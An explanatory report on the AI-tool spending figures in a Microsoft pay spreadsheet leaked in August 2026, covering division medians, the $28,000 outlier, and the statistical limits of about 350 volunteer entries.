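# AI tool spending across Microsoft divisions in the pay spreadsheet leaked in August 2026

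## What the spreadsheet recorded

In August 2026, Business Insider reported on a leaked spreadsheet in which Microsoft employees anonymously share their pay. In a column added that year, employees entered the dollar value of the AI tools they had used at work over the previous 28 days, a bill that Microsoft pays. About 350 people gave a figure. The median was about $300, and entries ranged from a few dollars to $28,000, with large differences between divisions.

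Microsoft had spent years urging its staff to use AI, according to Ynetnews' *$28,000 per employee in 28 days*, and by the summer of 2026 it had begun to examine the cost more closely. The spreadsheet listed dollar amounts for individual employees' AI use. It is not a company record, and several things about the amounts remain unclear, including how they were calculated.

### The sheet and its entries

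Microsoft employees fill in the sheet voluntarily and anonymously so that colleagues can compare their pay. The fullest account of its contents is Eastmoney's *微软员工自曝AI账单* (2026), a Chinese article by the news agency Cailian Press. The 2026 sheet has columns for base pay, raises, cash bonuses and stock awards, and a new column headed "AI $ Usage Per Month".

When the sheet leaked, it held nearly 600 entries, all from employees in the United States. About 350 included an AI figure, and the rest, roughly four in ten, left that column empty. The sheet doesn't include reasons for the gaps. Some employees may not have had access to the figure, and others may have used too little AI to bother reporting it.

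The sheet covers only American staff, so it is fairer to compare the 350 respondents with Microsoft's US workforce than with its whole workforce, which most of the coverage uses. In its annual report, Microsoft counted about 223,000 full-time employees on June 30, 2026, of whom 121,000 worked in the United States. About one in 350 of those US employees responded, and they chose to take part, which limits what their answers can show about everyone else.

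The $300 figure is a median, the middle value when all the values are sorted. If five employees had AI bills of $10, $120, $300, $700 and $28,000, the median would be $300, because two bills are smaller and two are larger. The mean, which is the total divided by the number of people, would be $5,826, far above four of the five bills. If the largest bill were $900 instead of $28,000, the mean would drop to $406, but the median would still be $300.

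About half of the 350 entries in the spreadsheet were below roughly $300 and about half were above. Because $300 is a median, multiplying it by the number of Microsoft employees would not give the company's spending on AI tools. Some outlets confused the median with the mean. *Сотрудники Microsoft тратят на ИИ в среднем $300 в месяц* (2026), from the Russian marketing site Sostav, has staff spending $300 "on average", and Narayan (2026), writing for the personnel site HRKatha, introduced the division medians as "averages". The difference matters because the $28,000 entry alone adds $80 to the mean of the 350 entries.

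### Where employees got the number

Employees copied the amount into the sheet from an internal Microsoft tool. InternetUA's *Працівник Microsoft витратив 28 тисяч доларів на використання ШІ за місяць* (2026), citing Business Insider, explained that the tool displays a person's AI use and its cost. A Microsoft spokesperson said the tool was still in early testing. An entry copied from a tool is better evidence than a guess from memory, but readers cannot check entries against the tool because the sheet is anonymous.

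The dollar amounts are based on tokens, the units of text that AI models read and write. A token is often part of a word, so a long word might be three tokens and a short word one. Suppliers commonly charge for both the tokens a model takes in and the tokens it produces, so a long document costs more to process than a short question.

Many of the tools that programmers use are agents. An agent is an AI system that works through a task in many steps and calls a model again at each step. Asked to repair a fault in a program, an agent might read several files, write a change, run a test, read the error message and try again. Each of those steps uses more tokens, while an ordinary question to a chatbot may need only one call to the model. TNW's *Microsoft tells employees to stop tokenmaxxing, sets division-level AI budgets* attributes the rise in companies' AI bills largely to agents, which use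 far more tokens per task than the older tools that merely completed a line of code. (Tokenmaxxing means using as many AI tokens as possible, whether or not the work needs them.)

The same article, from early August, mentions an internal dashboard where Microsoft employees can track their own AI use. An earlier dashboard had shown the company's heaviest token users since January, according to Gergely in *The Pulse*, an issue of a newsletter for software engineers. It is not clear whether the tool behind the spreadsheet column is one of these dashboards or a separate system. Microsoft could not simply give such a tool to all its staff abroad. TNW's *Microsoft staff are burning a median $300 a month on AI* (2026) points out that in Germany, works councils, the elected bodies that represent employees, have a legal say over technical devices that can monitor behaviour or performance.

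The column heading refers to a month, but the tool's window is 28 days. At a steady $300 per window, spending would come to about $3,900 over the 13 windows in a year, or $325 per calendar month. Two employees who opened the tool a few weeks apart would also have reported on different periods. Microsoft made a cheaper model the default for internal use in early August, so the same task could have cost less in one person's window than in another's.

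### What the dollar figure may leave out

The tool's method for converting tokens into dollars is not public. It could use list prices, which outside customers pay, or Microsoft's own cost, which may be much lower. TechRadar's *Microsoft cracks down on employee AI use after one worker spent $28,000* describes the column as a "USD equivalent" of the AI an employee consumed. That wording fits a conversion from usage better than a sum taken from an invoice, but it doesn't specify the rate. List prices would have been easy to find because GitHub, the Microsoft subsidiary that sells the coding assistant GitHub Copilot, began billing its customers by use in April 2026, according to ITPro's *Microsoft has joined the growing list of companies cracking down on ‘tokenmaxxing’*.

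Meta's AI use suggests how much the two methods can differ. Its employees used 60.2 trillion tokens in 30 days. Gergely noted that those tokens would have cost $900 million at Anthropic's public prices, but that Meta was probably buying at a discount and might have paid something over $100 million. The lower figure is a guess. If the ratio of actual cost to list price were the same for Microsoft, $300 of AI use at list price would actually cost it about $33.

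The choice of price affects the size of the bills more than comparisons between them. If the tool applied the same discount to everyone, each division's bill would shrink by the same percentage and the ratios between them would stay the same, but discounts that varied by model would change the ratios too.

A second uncertainty, which could distort comparisons more, is which products the tool counts. The column heading refers only to "AI", and the list of products is not public. The tool probably counts GitHub Copilot, since the internal guidelines on AI spending that Microsoft updated in August concern it. It may also count Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant built into office programs such as Word and Excel, or coding tools from other companies. Someone who worked mostly in a product the tool doesn't count would show a small AI bill even after a month of heavy use.

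### Who pays

Several outlets described the figures in a way that suggests employees bought the tools themselves. The clearest example is a Sostav subheading about workers' "personal expenses" on AI. TNW wrote of the median employee spending the money "on themselves". Landymore (2026), in *Microsoft Tokenmaxxing King Spent $28,000 on AI in a Single Month*, remarked that the sum was probably more than the employee's salary, which also suggests that the employee paid.

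The AI spending in the spreadsheet was Microsoft's money, not its employees' own. In an email to staff in early August, Jay Parikh, the executive vice president who runs the CoreAI division, wrote about getting more value from "our token investment" and managing spending on tokens like any other critical resource. TechRadar's *'Tokenmaxxing is not what we are optimizing for'* quotes the email and adds that each division has had an "AI token budget target" since July 2026. A company has no reason to budget for what employees buy with their own wages. 404 Media's *Microsoft Tells Engineers ‘Tokenmaxxing Is Not What We Are Optimizing For’*, the first report of the email, also describes limits on what engineers can spend on AI tools at work. An internal Microsoft tool also wouldn't normally have a record of subscriptions that employees took out at home.

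Part of the confusion comes from the word "spent," which people in large companies also use for things their employer paid for. The employee with the $28,000 entry spent the money only in that sense. The employee worked in Customer and Partner Solutions, Microsoft's sales and customer organization.

### The comparison with a $30 subscription

TNW compared the $300 median with the price of Microsoft 365 Copilot, which costs $30 a month for each seat, a subscription for one named user. The $30 price is a familiar reference point for what companies pay to give an office worker AI, since the consulting firm Accenture gave seats to 743,000 people in the spring of 2026. The median AI bill in the spreadsheet, which covers 28 days, is ten times as high, or nearly eleven times when adjusted to a calendar month.

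The two amounts measure different things. A seat price is flat, so the customer pays $30 for a person who opens Copilot twice a month and $30 for a person who has it open all day. The seller can charge everyone the same because light users help cover the cost of heavy ones. Under metered pricing, the charge depends on use, and Fortune (2026) observed that work under token-based pricing becomes more expensive the more people use the tools. One employee's metered bill can therefore be a hundred times another's, even though both have the same software.

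Microsoft tells customers on its Copilot plans page that everyday AI comes with the licence, while advanced AI, which it describes as work the user hands off, is "billed as you use it". An AI bill of $300 most likely includes a good deal of this advanced work. The $30 price of a Copilot seat does not depend on how many tokens its owner uses, so a bill ten times as high does not show that the median respondent used ten times as many tokens as an office worker with a seat, or got ten times as much out of AI. If the internal tool counts only metered use, a respondent could also have a Copilot seat on top of the reported bill.

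TNW reported that companies including AT&T, Uber and Walmart began to restrict employees' AI spending in the summer of 2026, after they found that they could not budget for tools priced per token as they had for tools priced per seat.

### How the figures spread

Business Insider published the figures first. Cailian Press had published a Chinese version by August 25, crediting the analysis only to "media". On August 26, TNW, InternetUA and Sostav named Business Insider as their source, although InternetUA had taken its text from another Ukrainian site.

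On the same day, the technology site Gadget Review published Edison's two-minute article, *One Microsoft Employee Spent $28,000 on AI in 28 Days*, which some later outlets treated as the original source. TechRadar credited the figures to Gadget Review on August 27, and Narayan did the same on August 31. Between those dates, Landymore credited Business Insider with the leak and Gadget Review with noticing the highest entry.

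The other outlets that reported the $300 median repeated Business Insider's analysis of one spreadsheet, so their agreement suggests that they copied the numbers correctly but does not independently confirm them. TNW had used the spreadsheet's pay columns for its own article that week, but it too relied on Business Insider for the AI findings. The Microsoft statement these outlets repeat is about the tool's early stage of testing and does not confirm that the spreadsheet's entries are accurate.

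Some retellings added claims that the figures cannot support. TechRadar's summary says workers spend $10,000 to $28,000 "every month", but each entry covers a single 28-day window, and spending in the next might have been quite different. Both TechRadar's headline and the summary of Edison's article present Microsoft's new spending controls as a response to the $28,000 bill. The division budgets date from July, and Parikh's email from the first days of August, about three weeks before the spreadsheet became news. Managers may have seen large bills on their own systems before then, but there is no evidence that the $28,000 bill prompted the change.

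## The seven division medians and what the division names cover

Seven Microsoft divisions have a reported median AI bill, and TechRadar listed all seven. Sostav and TNW, both following Business Insider, gave the same amounts for the divisions they mentioned. Together they covered every division except Experiences + Devices, for which TechRadar gave $250.

| Division | Median AI bill over 28 days | Multiple of the overall median ($300) | Per working day |
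|---|---|---|---|
| CoreAI | $975 | 3.25 | $49 |
| Security | $526 | 1.75 | $26 |
| Microsoft AI | $490 | 1.63 | $25 |
| Cloud + AI | $325 | 1.08 | $16 |
| Experiences + Devices | $250 | 0.83 | $13 |
| Azure | $241 | 0.80 | $12 |
| Customer and Partner Solutions | $134 | 0.45 | $7 |

The last column shows each median divided by 20, the number of working days in four weeks. Someone who took one of those weeks off would have worked 15 days, so a bill equal to the CoreAI median would come to $65 a day.

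### How far apart the divisions are

CoreAI's median is 7.3 times that of Customer and Partner Solutions. Most of that gap is at the top and bottom of the table, where CoreAI's median is almost twice Security's and Azure's is almost twice that of Customer and Partner Solutions. The five medians in between range from $241 to $526, so the highest is only 2.2 times the lowest.

Security's median is only $36 above Microsoft AI's, a difference of less than $2 per working day, and the Experiences + Devices median is only $9 above Azure's. Because the groups are small, a few more entries could reverse the order of either pair. The safest reading is that CoreAI came first and Customer and Partner Solutions last, with two divisions near $500 and three around $250 to $325 in between.

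The average of the seven medians is $420, and the overall median is $300. They differ because the average gives every division the same weight, however many of its employees responded, while the overall median gives every respondent the same weight. A division's median is also a poor predictor of any one person's spending. The $28,000 entry, for example, came from the division with the lowest median.

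### CoreAI

Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, created CoreAI in January 2025 to build the software programmers use to make AI applications. The division took in the Developer Division, which makes Microsoft's programming tools, and the AI Platform group, as Nadella explained in *Introducing CoreAI* (2025). It also took in three teams from the office of the chief technology officer, one working on Microsoft's AI supercomputer, one on the software that runs agents, and one on the productivity of Microsoft's own engineers.

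Its products include GitHub Copilot, the code editor VS Code and Azure AI Foundry, a service for building AI applications. Outside companies and Microsoft's other divisions use them. Its staff are largely engineers who write software for other engineers.

Jay Parikh has run CoreAI since it began. Nadella also gave Parikh's group the lead on developer productivity across Microsoft. CoreAI therefore makes at least one of the tools that the AI bills probably include, and it influences how the company's other programmers use such tools.

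### Security

The Security division sells software that protects customers' computers, accounts and data. Charlie Bell joined from Amazon in 2021 to run it, and his title covered security, compliance, identity and management, according to CRN's *Microsoft’s Rajesh Jha To Retire, CEO Satya Nadella Promotes Seven Executives*. Business Insider's *Microsoft’s AI Reboot Reshapes Satya Nadella’s Leadership Team* (2026) put the organization's size at 10,000 people.

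Hayete Gallot took over in February 2026. She had spent more than 15 years at Microsoft before leaving for Google Cloud, where she was president of customer experience (Nadella, 2026, *Updates in two of our core priorities*). Bell moved to a new role in engineering quality and no longer manages anyone.

The leader changed, but the division itself seems to have stayed much the same. Security is probably among the easiest of the seven names to match to one group of people, but it doesn't cover everyone at Microsoft who works on security. Other divisions have taken part in the Secure Future Initiative, a company-wide programme that followed a 2023 breach of US government email accounts. An engineer who fixes security faults in Windows would normally belong to the Windows organization.

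### Cloud + AI and Azure

Cloud + AI is the engineering division that builds Azure, Microsoft's cloud service, which rents computing power, storage and databases to customers over the internet. Scott Guthrie leads the division and kept it when Nadella set up CoreAI. At the time, Nadella expected the cloud infrastructure business to become Microsoft's largest. Guthrie's organization also includes the data analytics platform Fabric, whose head, Arun Ulag, reports to him. Its staff include the engineers who work on Azure's servers and databases and those who work on Maia, Microsoft's own system for running AI in its data centres.

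Azure is part of Cloud + AI, but the two have separate medians. An engineer on Azure's storage service could truthfully give either name, so two people on the same team might have given different ones. It is not clear whether employees chose their division from a list or typed it in.

The $84 gap between the two medians is about $4 per working day, and it may only reflect how people described themselves. It could also be a real difference if engineers on newer AI infrastructure prefer the broader name, while those who maintain established cloud services call their division Azure. The sheet's pay columns slightly support this second explanation. Cloud and AI roles had the highest salaries, up to $450,000, and most of the largest stock awards, according to TNW's *Microsoft employees built their own pay spreadsheet, and it shows two companies*. People who earn that much may do different work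 from the typical Azure engineer, but the pay figures don't show how much AI they used.

If the two groups were merged, their combined median would lie between their separate medians of $241 and $325. The combined division could rank above or below Experiences + Devices, whose median is $250, depending on how many people gave each name.

Teams outside Guthrie's division also use the name Azure. Azure AI Foundry belongs to CoreAI. A corporate vice president for Azure product marketing wrote a post on Microsoft's corporate blog in September 2026, and marketing at Microsoft comes under the commercial business. Some of the people who entered "Azure" may therefore have worked in neither Cloud + AI nor engineering.

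### Microsoft AI after March 2026

Microsoft set up Microsoft AI in March 2024 under Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of the AI laboratory DeepMind. The division ran consumer products such as the Copilot chatbot, the search engine Bing and the web browser Edge. By 2025 it had about 10,000 employees.

On March 17, 2026, Nadella split this work between Jacob Andreou and Suleyman. In *Announcing Copilot leadership update*, Nadella and Suleyman told staff that Microsoft would combine the separate organizations that developed Copilot for consumers and for businesses. Andreou, who had led product and growth at Microsoft AI, took over the design and engineering of the Copilot experience and began reporting to Nadella. Suleyman kept the work on AI models, with the stated aim of delivering leading models for Microsoft over the next five years. An organizational chart that Business Insider saw in the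 spring showed about 650 people under Suleyman.

The separation was partial. Andreou kept a secondary reporting line (a "dotted line") to Suleyman, according to CRN's *Microsoft Reorganizes Copilot Team, Names Jacob Andreou EVP Reporting To CEO Nadella*. Suleyman also planned to stay involved in running Microsoft AI day to day.

By August, "Microsoft AI" could mean either Suleyman's 650 or so model builders or the much larger organization that had the name until March. The second meaning fits the spreadsheet better. Even if all 650 model builders worked in the United States, they would have reported only about two AI bills at the sheet's overall response rate, too few for a useful median. Unless the model builders were unusually likely to respond, many of the people behind the $490 median probably worked on Copilot, Bing or other products.

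### Experiences + Devices after July 1, 2026

Experiences + Devices, headed by Rajesh Jha, was responsible for Windows, Office, Microsoft 365 and the business version of Copilot. In March 2026 Jha announced that he would retire after more than 35 years at the company. In *Microsoft announces Experiences + Devices leadership changes*, Jha and Nadella named no single successor. Instead, four of Jha's executives would report directly to Nadella.

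Warren (2026), in *Microsoft’s Office and LinkedIn chief now runs Teams in latest reshuffle*, described how Microsoft divided up the organization in May:

- Ryan Roslansky, who already ran Office, added the meeting and messaging program Teams and became head of a new Work Experiences Group.
- Charles Lamanna took charge of a group called Copilot, Agents, and Platform. It includes the core services of Microsoft 365, the file services OneDrive and SharePoint, and parts of Dynamics 365, Microsoft's business software.
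- Pavan Davuluri stayed at the head of Windows and Devices, which also makes Surface computers.
- Perry Clarke became chief technology officer for application systems, with responsibility for how Microsoft 365 and Copilot fit together with AI models, Azure and chips.

Experiences + Devices no longer had its own head after Jha stepped down on July 1. The spreadsheet, which became news eight weeks later, still gave a median under the old name. Employees may have kept using the familiar name, or the sheet may have used a list of divisions from before the change.

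In either case, the $250 median covers people who by August worked in at least three separate organizations, including laptop designers and engineers who keep Microsoft 365 running. The median could be $250 if a Windows group was at $150 and a Copilot group at $500, or if several groups were all close to $250.

Product names are little help in sorting employees by division. In August 2026, for example, an engineer working on Microsoft 365 Copilot might have entered Experiences + Devices (median $250), while one working on the consumer Copilot might have entered Microsoft AI (median $490). Engineers on GitHub Copilot, a separate product, belong to CoreAI (median $975).

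### Customer and Partner Solutions

Customer and Partner Solutions sells Microsoft's products to businesses and governments, partly through other companies that resell or install them. It is the only one of the seven divisions whose main work is not engineering. Judson Althoff, a sales executive who joined Microsoft in 2013, built it into what Nadella called the company's "most important growth engine", according to Nasni Consultants' *Microsoft Announces Major Reorganization to Navigate ‘Tectonic AI Platform Shift’*.

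In October 2025 Nadella made Althoff chief executive of the whole commercial business. Technology Record's *Judson Althoff to lead combined commercial teams* reported that marketing and operations also moved under him. In February 2026 Althoff promoted four of his leaders to executive vice president. Their responsibilities include getting customers' new software into use quickly, according to Rallies' *Microsoft’s Commercial CEO Promotes Four Leaders to EVP Roles*. The division therefore needs technical staff as well as salespeople, and its $134 median probably combines quite different kinds of work.

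Customer and Partner Solutions is narrower than the commercial business. A marketing employee who reports up to Althoff might have entered that name or something else.

The commercial organization was also shrinking that summer. On July 6, about seven weeks before the first reports on the spreadsheet, Microsoft announced that it would cut about 4,800 jobs, or 2.1% of its workforce. Ramel (2026) reported in *Microsoft Restructures Workforce, Eliminates About 4,800 Positions* that most of the cuts were in the Commercial and Xbox organizations.

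### Do divisions with AI in their names spend more?

The three divisions with AI in their names tend to have higher median AI tool spending than the other four. CoreAI ranks first, Microsoft AI third and Cloud + AI fourth. When each of the three is compared with each of the other four, the division with AI in its name has the higher median in 10 of 12 pairs.

Both exceptions involve Security. Its median is 7% above Microsoft AI's, a gap small enough that it could be due to chance in who responded. Its median is also 62% above Cloud + AI's, which is harder to explain that way. A division can also work on AI without having it in its name. In October 2026, for example, Gallot published *Securing the agentic insider*, a post about agents as a security problem.

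The rule also depends on counting Azure as a division without AI in its name, although Azure belongs to Cloud + AI. Moving Azure to the AI side still leaves 12 pairs, but the AI side then has the higher median in only 8. If the seven medians were assigned to the names at random, the AI side would have the higher median in 10 or more pairs about one time in nine, and in 8 or more almost one time in three, so neither result is rare enough to establish a rule.

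Division names are a weak guide to the work people do. Cloud + AI has had AI in its name since 2018, years before Microsoft's programmers had coding assistants. In 2023 it still included GitHub and the programming tool Visual Studio, but Nadella moved the developer tools to CoreAI when he created that division. Much of the work that "AI" might bring to mind now happens in CoreAI, whose median is three times as high as Cloud + AI's. People's jobs and the tools they have for them probably matter more to spending than the name of their division.

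### Units without a reported median

Several large parts of Microsoft have no reported median, including Xbox, the gaming business. Xbox employees did fill in the spreadsheet, and TNW found that their base salaries reached about $218,000. Perhaps too few of them entered their AI spending for a useful median.

There is also no median for LinkedIn, the professional network Microsoft owns, for Microsoft's research laboratories, or for its central departments, such as finance, human resources and legal affairs. LinkedIn's chief executive, Daniel Shapero, reports to Roslansky, who also ran part of the former Experiences + Devices.

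Some of the roughly 350 AI bills may have come from these units. If so, they count toward the overall median of $300 but not toward any of the seven division medians. The Customer and Partner Solutions median of $134 is the lowest only among the divisions with a reported figure. A finance or legal department where few people write software might well have had a lower one.

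## The $28,000 entry and the limits of 350 volunteers

The largest AI bill in the spreadsheet, $28,000, came from an employee in Customer and Partner Solutions. TechRadar also reported the highest bills in three engineering divisions.

| Division | Largest AI bill over 28 days | Per working day | Multiple of the division's median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer and Partner Solutions | $28,000 | $1,400 | 209 |
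| CoreAI | $16,000 | $800 | 16 |
| Cloud + AI | $15,000 | $750 | 46 |
| Security | $10,000 | $500 | 19 |

The $28,000 bill averages $1,000 a day over the 28 days, including weekends, and is about 93 times the overall median of $300. There may have been very large bills besides these four. Ynetnews reported that individual employees in several departments exceeded $10,000, and Landymore added that others, sometimes in the same department, used only tens of dollars' worth of AI.

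Landymore's guess that the $28,000 was more than the employee's salary is probably right. Base pay in the sheet ran from $111,000 a year at level 59 of Microsoft's job grades to $280,000 at level 67, according to TNW. That is about $8,500 to $21,500 over 28 days, before bonuses and stock. Only the best-paid Cloud and AI roles, at up to $450,000 a year, paid more than $28,000 in that time. The median AI bill is only 1% to 4% of base pay across those levels.

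### Extreme user or typing error?

TechRadar described the $28,000 figure as "either an extreme or a mistake." Employees entered the amounts themselves and anonymously, so nobody can ask the person who entered this one to confirm it.

Someone could have entered $28,000 by adding a zero to a bill of $2,800 or by leaving the decimal point out of $280.00. An added zero would help to explain why the highest bill came from the division with the lowest median. A bill of $2,800 is 21 times the median for Customer and Partner Solutions, and the highest bills in CoreAI and Security are close to the same multiple of their own medians.

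The employee might also have entered a whole team's spending or a total for longer than 28 days by mistake, or made the entry as a joke. The tracking tool, still in early testing, could have displayed a wrong amount that the employee copied correctly.

However, individuals at other companies do run up bills of this size. Huang, Brookhart and Patel (2026), in *TokenBudgeting*, reported that a handful of people at their own firm, SemiAnalysis, spend four- or five-figure sums on AI per day. They also reported that the heaviest user at Meta went through about 280 billion tokens in 30 days. Even at ten cents per million tokens, that would cost $28,000. Gergely's lower guess for what Meta paid works out at about $1.70 per million, which would put the bill above $450,000.

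The other entries in the sheet also make $28,000 look less strange. Spending often roughly follows a lognormal distribution, in which most amounts are modest, a few are very large, and bills at least ten times the median are about as common as bills a tenth of it or less. If the sheet followed this pattern, and if $16,000, $15,000 and $10,000 were the second, third and fourth highest of the 350 bills, about two-thirds of the bills would be between $64 and $1,400, and the highest would typically be around $27,000.

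The lowest bill would be around $3, which fits Eastmoney's account of employees who used only a few dollars' worth. The estimate relies on very few numbers, and the assumption about the ranking may be wrong. But if there were more bills above $10,000 than those in the table, the expected maximum would be higher than $27,000, and the top entry would be even less surprising.

The entry is much more unusual within its own division, at 209 times the median. But the division employs technical staff as well as salespeople, so a median of $134 is weak evidence of what its heaviest user might need. Even if someone added a zero by mistake, the employee would still be unusual, since $2,800 is a large bill for that division. The entry seems somewhat more likely to be a real bill than a mistake, but the evidence is too thin to base any conclusion about Microsoft on this one entry.

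### What one large bill does to a mean

The coverage doesn't give the mean of the 350 bills, but it gives enough to work out a minimum. When the bills are sorted, the upper half contains 175 people, each with a bill of at least about $300. Four of them are the employees in the table above, whose bills add up to $69,000. The mean would be lowest if the remaining 171 had bills of exactly $300 and everyone in the lower half had used nothing:

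(171 × $300 + $69,000) ÷ 350 ≈ $344

The true mean must be higher, because people in the lower half used some AI and many in the upper half used more than $300 worth. If the bills followed the lognormal pattern, the mean would be around $1,000, more than three times the median.

This difference would matter to a finance department because the mean multiplied by the number of people gives the total cost. The 350 respondents would have used about $120,000 worth of AI in 28 days if the mean was $344, and $350,000 worth if it was $1,000. The $28,000 bill therefore accounts for at most 23% of the reported total, and the four largest known bills together account for at most 57%.

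A mistake in the $28,000 entry would also affect the mean much more than the median. If the true amount was $2,800, correcting the entry would lower the mean by $72 but leave the median unchanged, because the bill would still be in the upper half. If the true amount was $280, the mean would fall by $79. The bill would move into the lower half, shifting the median by one place in the ranking, which is probably only a few dollars.

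One bill has a much larger effect on the mean of a single division. If 25 people in Customer and Partner Solutions had reported their bills, the $28,000 entry would have added $1,120 to the division's mean, which is more than CoreAI's median of $975. Ranking by means could have put this sales division near the top of the seven because of one person.

Medians are therefore better for comparing typical employees in this sheet, but less useful for finding out where the money goes. A division where everyone's bill is $134 can have the same median as one where half the staff use very little and a few use $10,000 worth each, but the second costs far more.

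### How precise the medians are

If the 350 respondents were a random sample of Microsoft's US employees, a different sample would have produced a somewhat different median. A 95% confidence interval describes this uncertainty with a range, calculated by a method that captures the true value in about 95 of 100 random samples. For the median of 350 bills, the interval runs from about the 157th bill to the 194th, or about $245 to $370 under the lognormal pattern.

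The division medians are less certain because each is based on fewer people. The coverage doesn't give the number of respondents in any division. Splitting the 350 bills equally among the seven divisions would put 50 in each, but some respondents may have worked elsewhere in Microsoft, and the groups were probably uneven. Some could easily have had 25 people or fewer.

If a division had 25 randomly chosen entries, the 13th lowest would be the sample median, but the median for the whole division could be higher or lower. Each randomly chosen employee has an even chance of being below the division's median, so the number below it varies like the number of heads in 25 coin tosses.

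The true median is lower than the 8th entry only if at most seven of the 25 employees are below that median, which is as likely as getting seven or fewer heads in 25 coin tosses, or about 2.2%. The chance that the true median is higher than the 18th entry is the same. The range from the 8th entry to the 18th therefore contains the true median about 96% of the time, which is as close to 95% as this method can get with 25 entries.

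This range can be very wide in dollars. If Azure had 25 respondents, and their bills varied as much as those in the whole sheet seem to, the range around its $241 median would run from about $110 to $540. The reported medians of five other divisions fall inside that range, and only CoreAI's falls outside it.

With 25 random entries in each of two divisions, one median would have to be about three times the other for chance to be an unlikely explanation for the gap. Only six of the 21 pairs of divisions differ by that much. CoreAI's median is at least three times those of Cloud + AI, Experiences + Devices, Azure, and Customer and Partner Solutions. The medians of Security and Microsoft AI are also more than three times that of Customer and Partner Solutions. With 50 entries in each division, a ratio of a little over two would be enough to make chance unlikely.

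The 7.3-fold difference between CoreAI and Customer and Partner Solutions is therefore hard to attribute to chance unless the groups were very small.

### Who chose to answer

These intervals assume that respondents were chosen at random, but employees chose whether to take part. If people with large bills were more or less willing than others to report them, the medians would be biased, and the confidence intervals would not account for that bias.

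More volunteers would not solve the problem. With 35,000 respondents instead of 350, the interval would shrink to $300 plus or minus about $6. But if heavy users were still more willing to take part than light users, the whole interval would be too high.

Because so few employees responded, even a small difference in willingness to respond could distort the estimated median. Suppose that 0.43% of US employees with bills above $300 responded, but only 0.22% of those with smaller bills. The overall response rate would be about the same as the actual one, and half the respondents would still have bills above $300, but only a third of all US employees would. Under the lognormal pattern, the true median would be about $180. If the two response rates were swapped, it would be about $490. Both are well outside the $245 to $370 interval, which allows for chance alone.

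Heavy users were probably more willing to share their figures. They are more likely to know about the tracking tool and to be curious about how their bills compare with their colleagues'. Some may have been proud of their bills. Ynetnews reported that Microsoft employees had inflated their token use, sometimes with pointless prompts, to display higher figures in internal systems. Someone who did that would probably not mind adding the amount to an anonymous spreadsheet.

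The roughly 250 empty cells in the AI column also suggest that the $300 median is too high. The median for everyone in the sheet would be about $60 if all the employees who left the column blank had used almost no AI, and about $1,600 if they had all been hiding bills above $300. Neither extreme is likely, but employees who used little or no AI had an obvious reason to skip the column.

Heavy users also had reasons to keep quiet. In early August, Parikh told staff that tokenmaxxing was not the goal, and TechRadar reported that Microsoft was monitoring token use more closely to track heavy users. The sheet's anonymity protects these people least. Many employees have bills near $300, but only one in Customer and Partner Solutions may have a bill of $28,000, and a manager with access to the company's usage records could probably identify that person.

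The spreadsheet may also be missing some large bills from senior employees. In an article on software engineers' pay, Narayan pointed out that senior and higher-paid employees are less likely to contribute, so the spreadsheet may understate compensation. If senior engineers also use more AI, it would understate AI bills too. At one cybersecurity company that Huang and colleagues interviewed, the guideline was $800 a month for junior staff and $1,600 to $4,000 for more senior staff. Microsoft may not have the same pattern, since a senior manager who spends the day in meetings might use less AI than a junior programmer.

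People mainly come to the sheet to compare pay, so AI use can have had only a limited effect on who took part. TNW noted that employees with unusually good or bad pay outcomes have more reason to fill in such a sheet than people in the middle. That need not distort the AI figures much, because Business Insider found no meaningful link between employees' AI spending and their rewards. But that comparison covers only people who reported both, so it can't show how the others differed.

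The $300 median is probably more likely too high than too low for Microsoft's US staff as a whole, mainly because light users had little reason to report their spending. The size of the error is unknown, and large bills missing from the sheet could offset part of it.

Comparisons between divisions are more reliable if the same kinds of people volunteered in each. If every median were 40% too high, the ratios between them would still be correct, but they would be wrong if willingness to volunteer varied by division. A salesperson who rarely uses AI might skip the column, while a programmer in CoreAI might fill it in out of habit. The $134 median for Customer and Partner Solutions would then be too high, and the real gap between the two divisions would be larger than it appears. If CoreAI's heaviest users were especially willing to report their spending, the real gap would be smaller than it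 appears.

### Spending levels at other companies

Outside figures can help show whether the spreadsheet's amounts are plausible. The closest comparison comes from TNW's article on Parikh's email, which reported that many Microsoft engineers had been spending hundreds to a few thousand dollars a month on tokens. The basis for this range is unclear, but it appeared about three weeks before the spreadsheet became news, so it probably does not depend on who chose to contribute to the spreadsheet.

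The medians in the engineering divisions, from $241 to $975, fit the lower part of that range. The statement covers engineers, not salespeople or office staff, and "many" could mean a small minority. It supports the rough size of the typical bills in the sheet but not the largest ones, since $10,000 is well above "a few thousand".

Huang and colleagues collected figures for other companies up to the end of June 2026. Some are company totals divided by the total number of employees, and others are averages for developers who use one product. The table converts them to 28-day amounts.

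| Group | AI use per person over 28 days | Kind of figure |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft spreadsheet | $300 | Median of about 350 volunteers |
| Microsoft spreadsheet | At least $344 | Mean of the same volunteers |
| Developers using Claude Code | $140 to $230 | Mean, one product |
| Median company using Ramp | $10 | Mean across all its employees |
| Company at Ramp's 90th percentile | $560 | Mean across all its employees |
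| Company at Ramp's 99th percentile | $6,900 | Mean across all its employees |
| A global travel-technology company | $510 | Mean across all its employees |
| Meta | $3,850 | Estimated mean at list prices |

Huang and colleagues, citing Anthropic's documentation, give an average cost of $150 to $250 per developer per month for Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Because this is a mean, the fair comparison is with the mean of the Microsoft sheet. Even the minimum of $344 is about 1.4 times the top of Anthropic's range.

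Only 10% of Claude Code users spend more than $30 a day, according to the same documentation. CoreAI's median bill is equivalent to $49 per working day, so at least half of its respondents were above that level. Part of the difference may be that a bill in Microsoft's tool could include several products, while Anthropic's figure covers only Claude Code and leaves out anything its users spend on other assistants.

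Ramp supplies companies with payment cards and expense software, so it has a record of what its customers spend on AI. The median customer spends $136 per employee a year, while the customer at the 90th percentile spends about $7,300 and the one at the 99th spends almost $90,000. Huang and colleagues consider these customers more inclined to use new technology than most companies, and they estimate that the median Fortune 500 company spends well below $100 per employee.

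The Microsoft volunteers' mean of at least $344 is more than 30 times the $10 per employee at the median Ramp customer, but the two figures are not directly comparable. Ramp's figures divide a company's spending by all of its employees, including those who never open an AI tool, while the Microsoft mean covers only people who entered an amount. A mean across Microsoft's whole workforce might be much lower.

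Average AI spending at the travel-technology company depends heavily on which employees are counted. The company has 1,500 employees, including 800 engineers, and spends a little under $10 million a year on AI. That is about $510 per employee over 28 days. If the engineers accounted for all of it, their mean would be about $960, close to the CoreAI median. This suggests that a bill near $1,000 is not exceptional for an engineer at a company that uses AI heavily, although the median engineer there could spend much less than $960.

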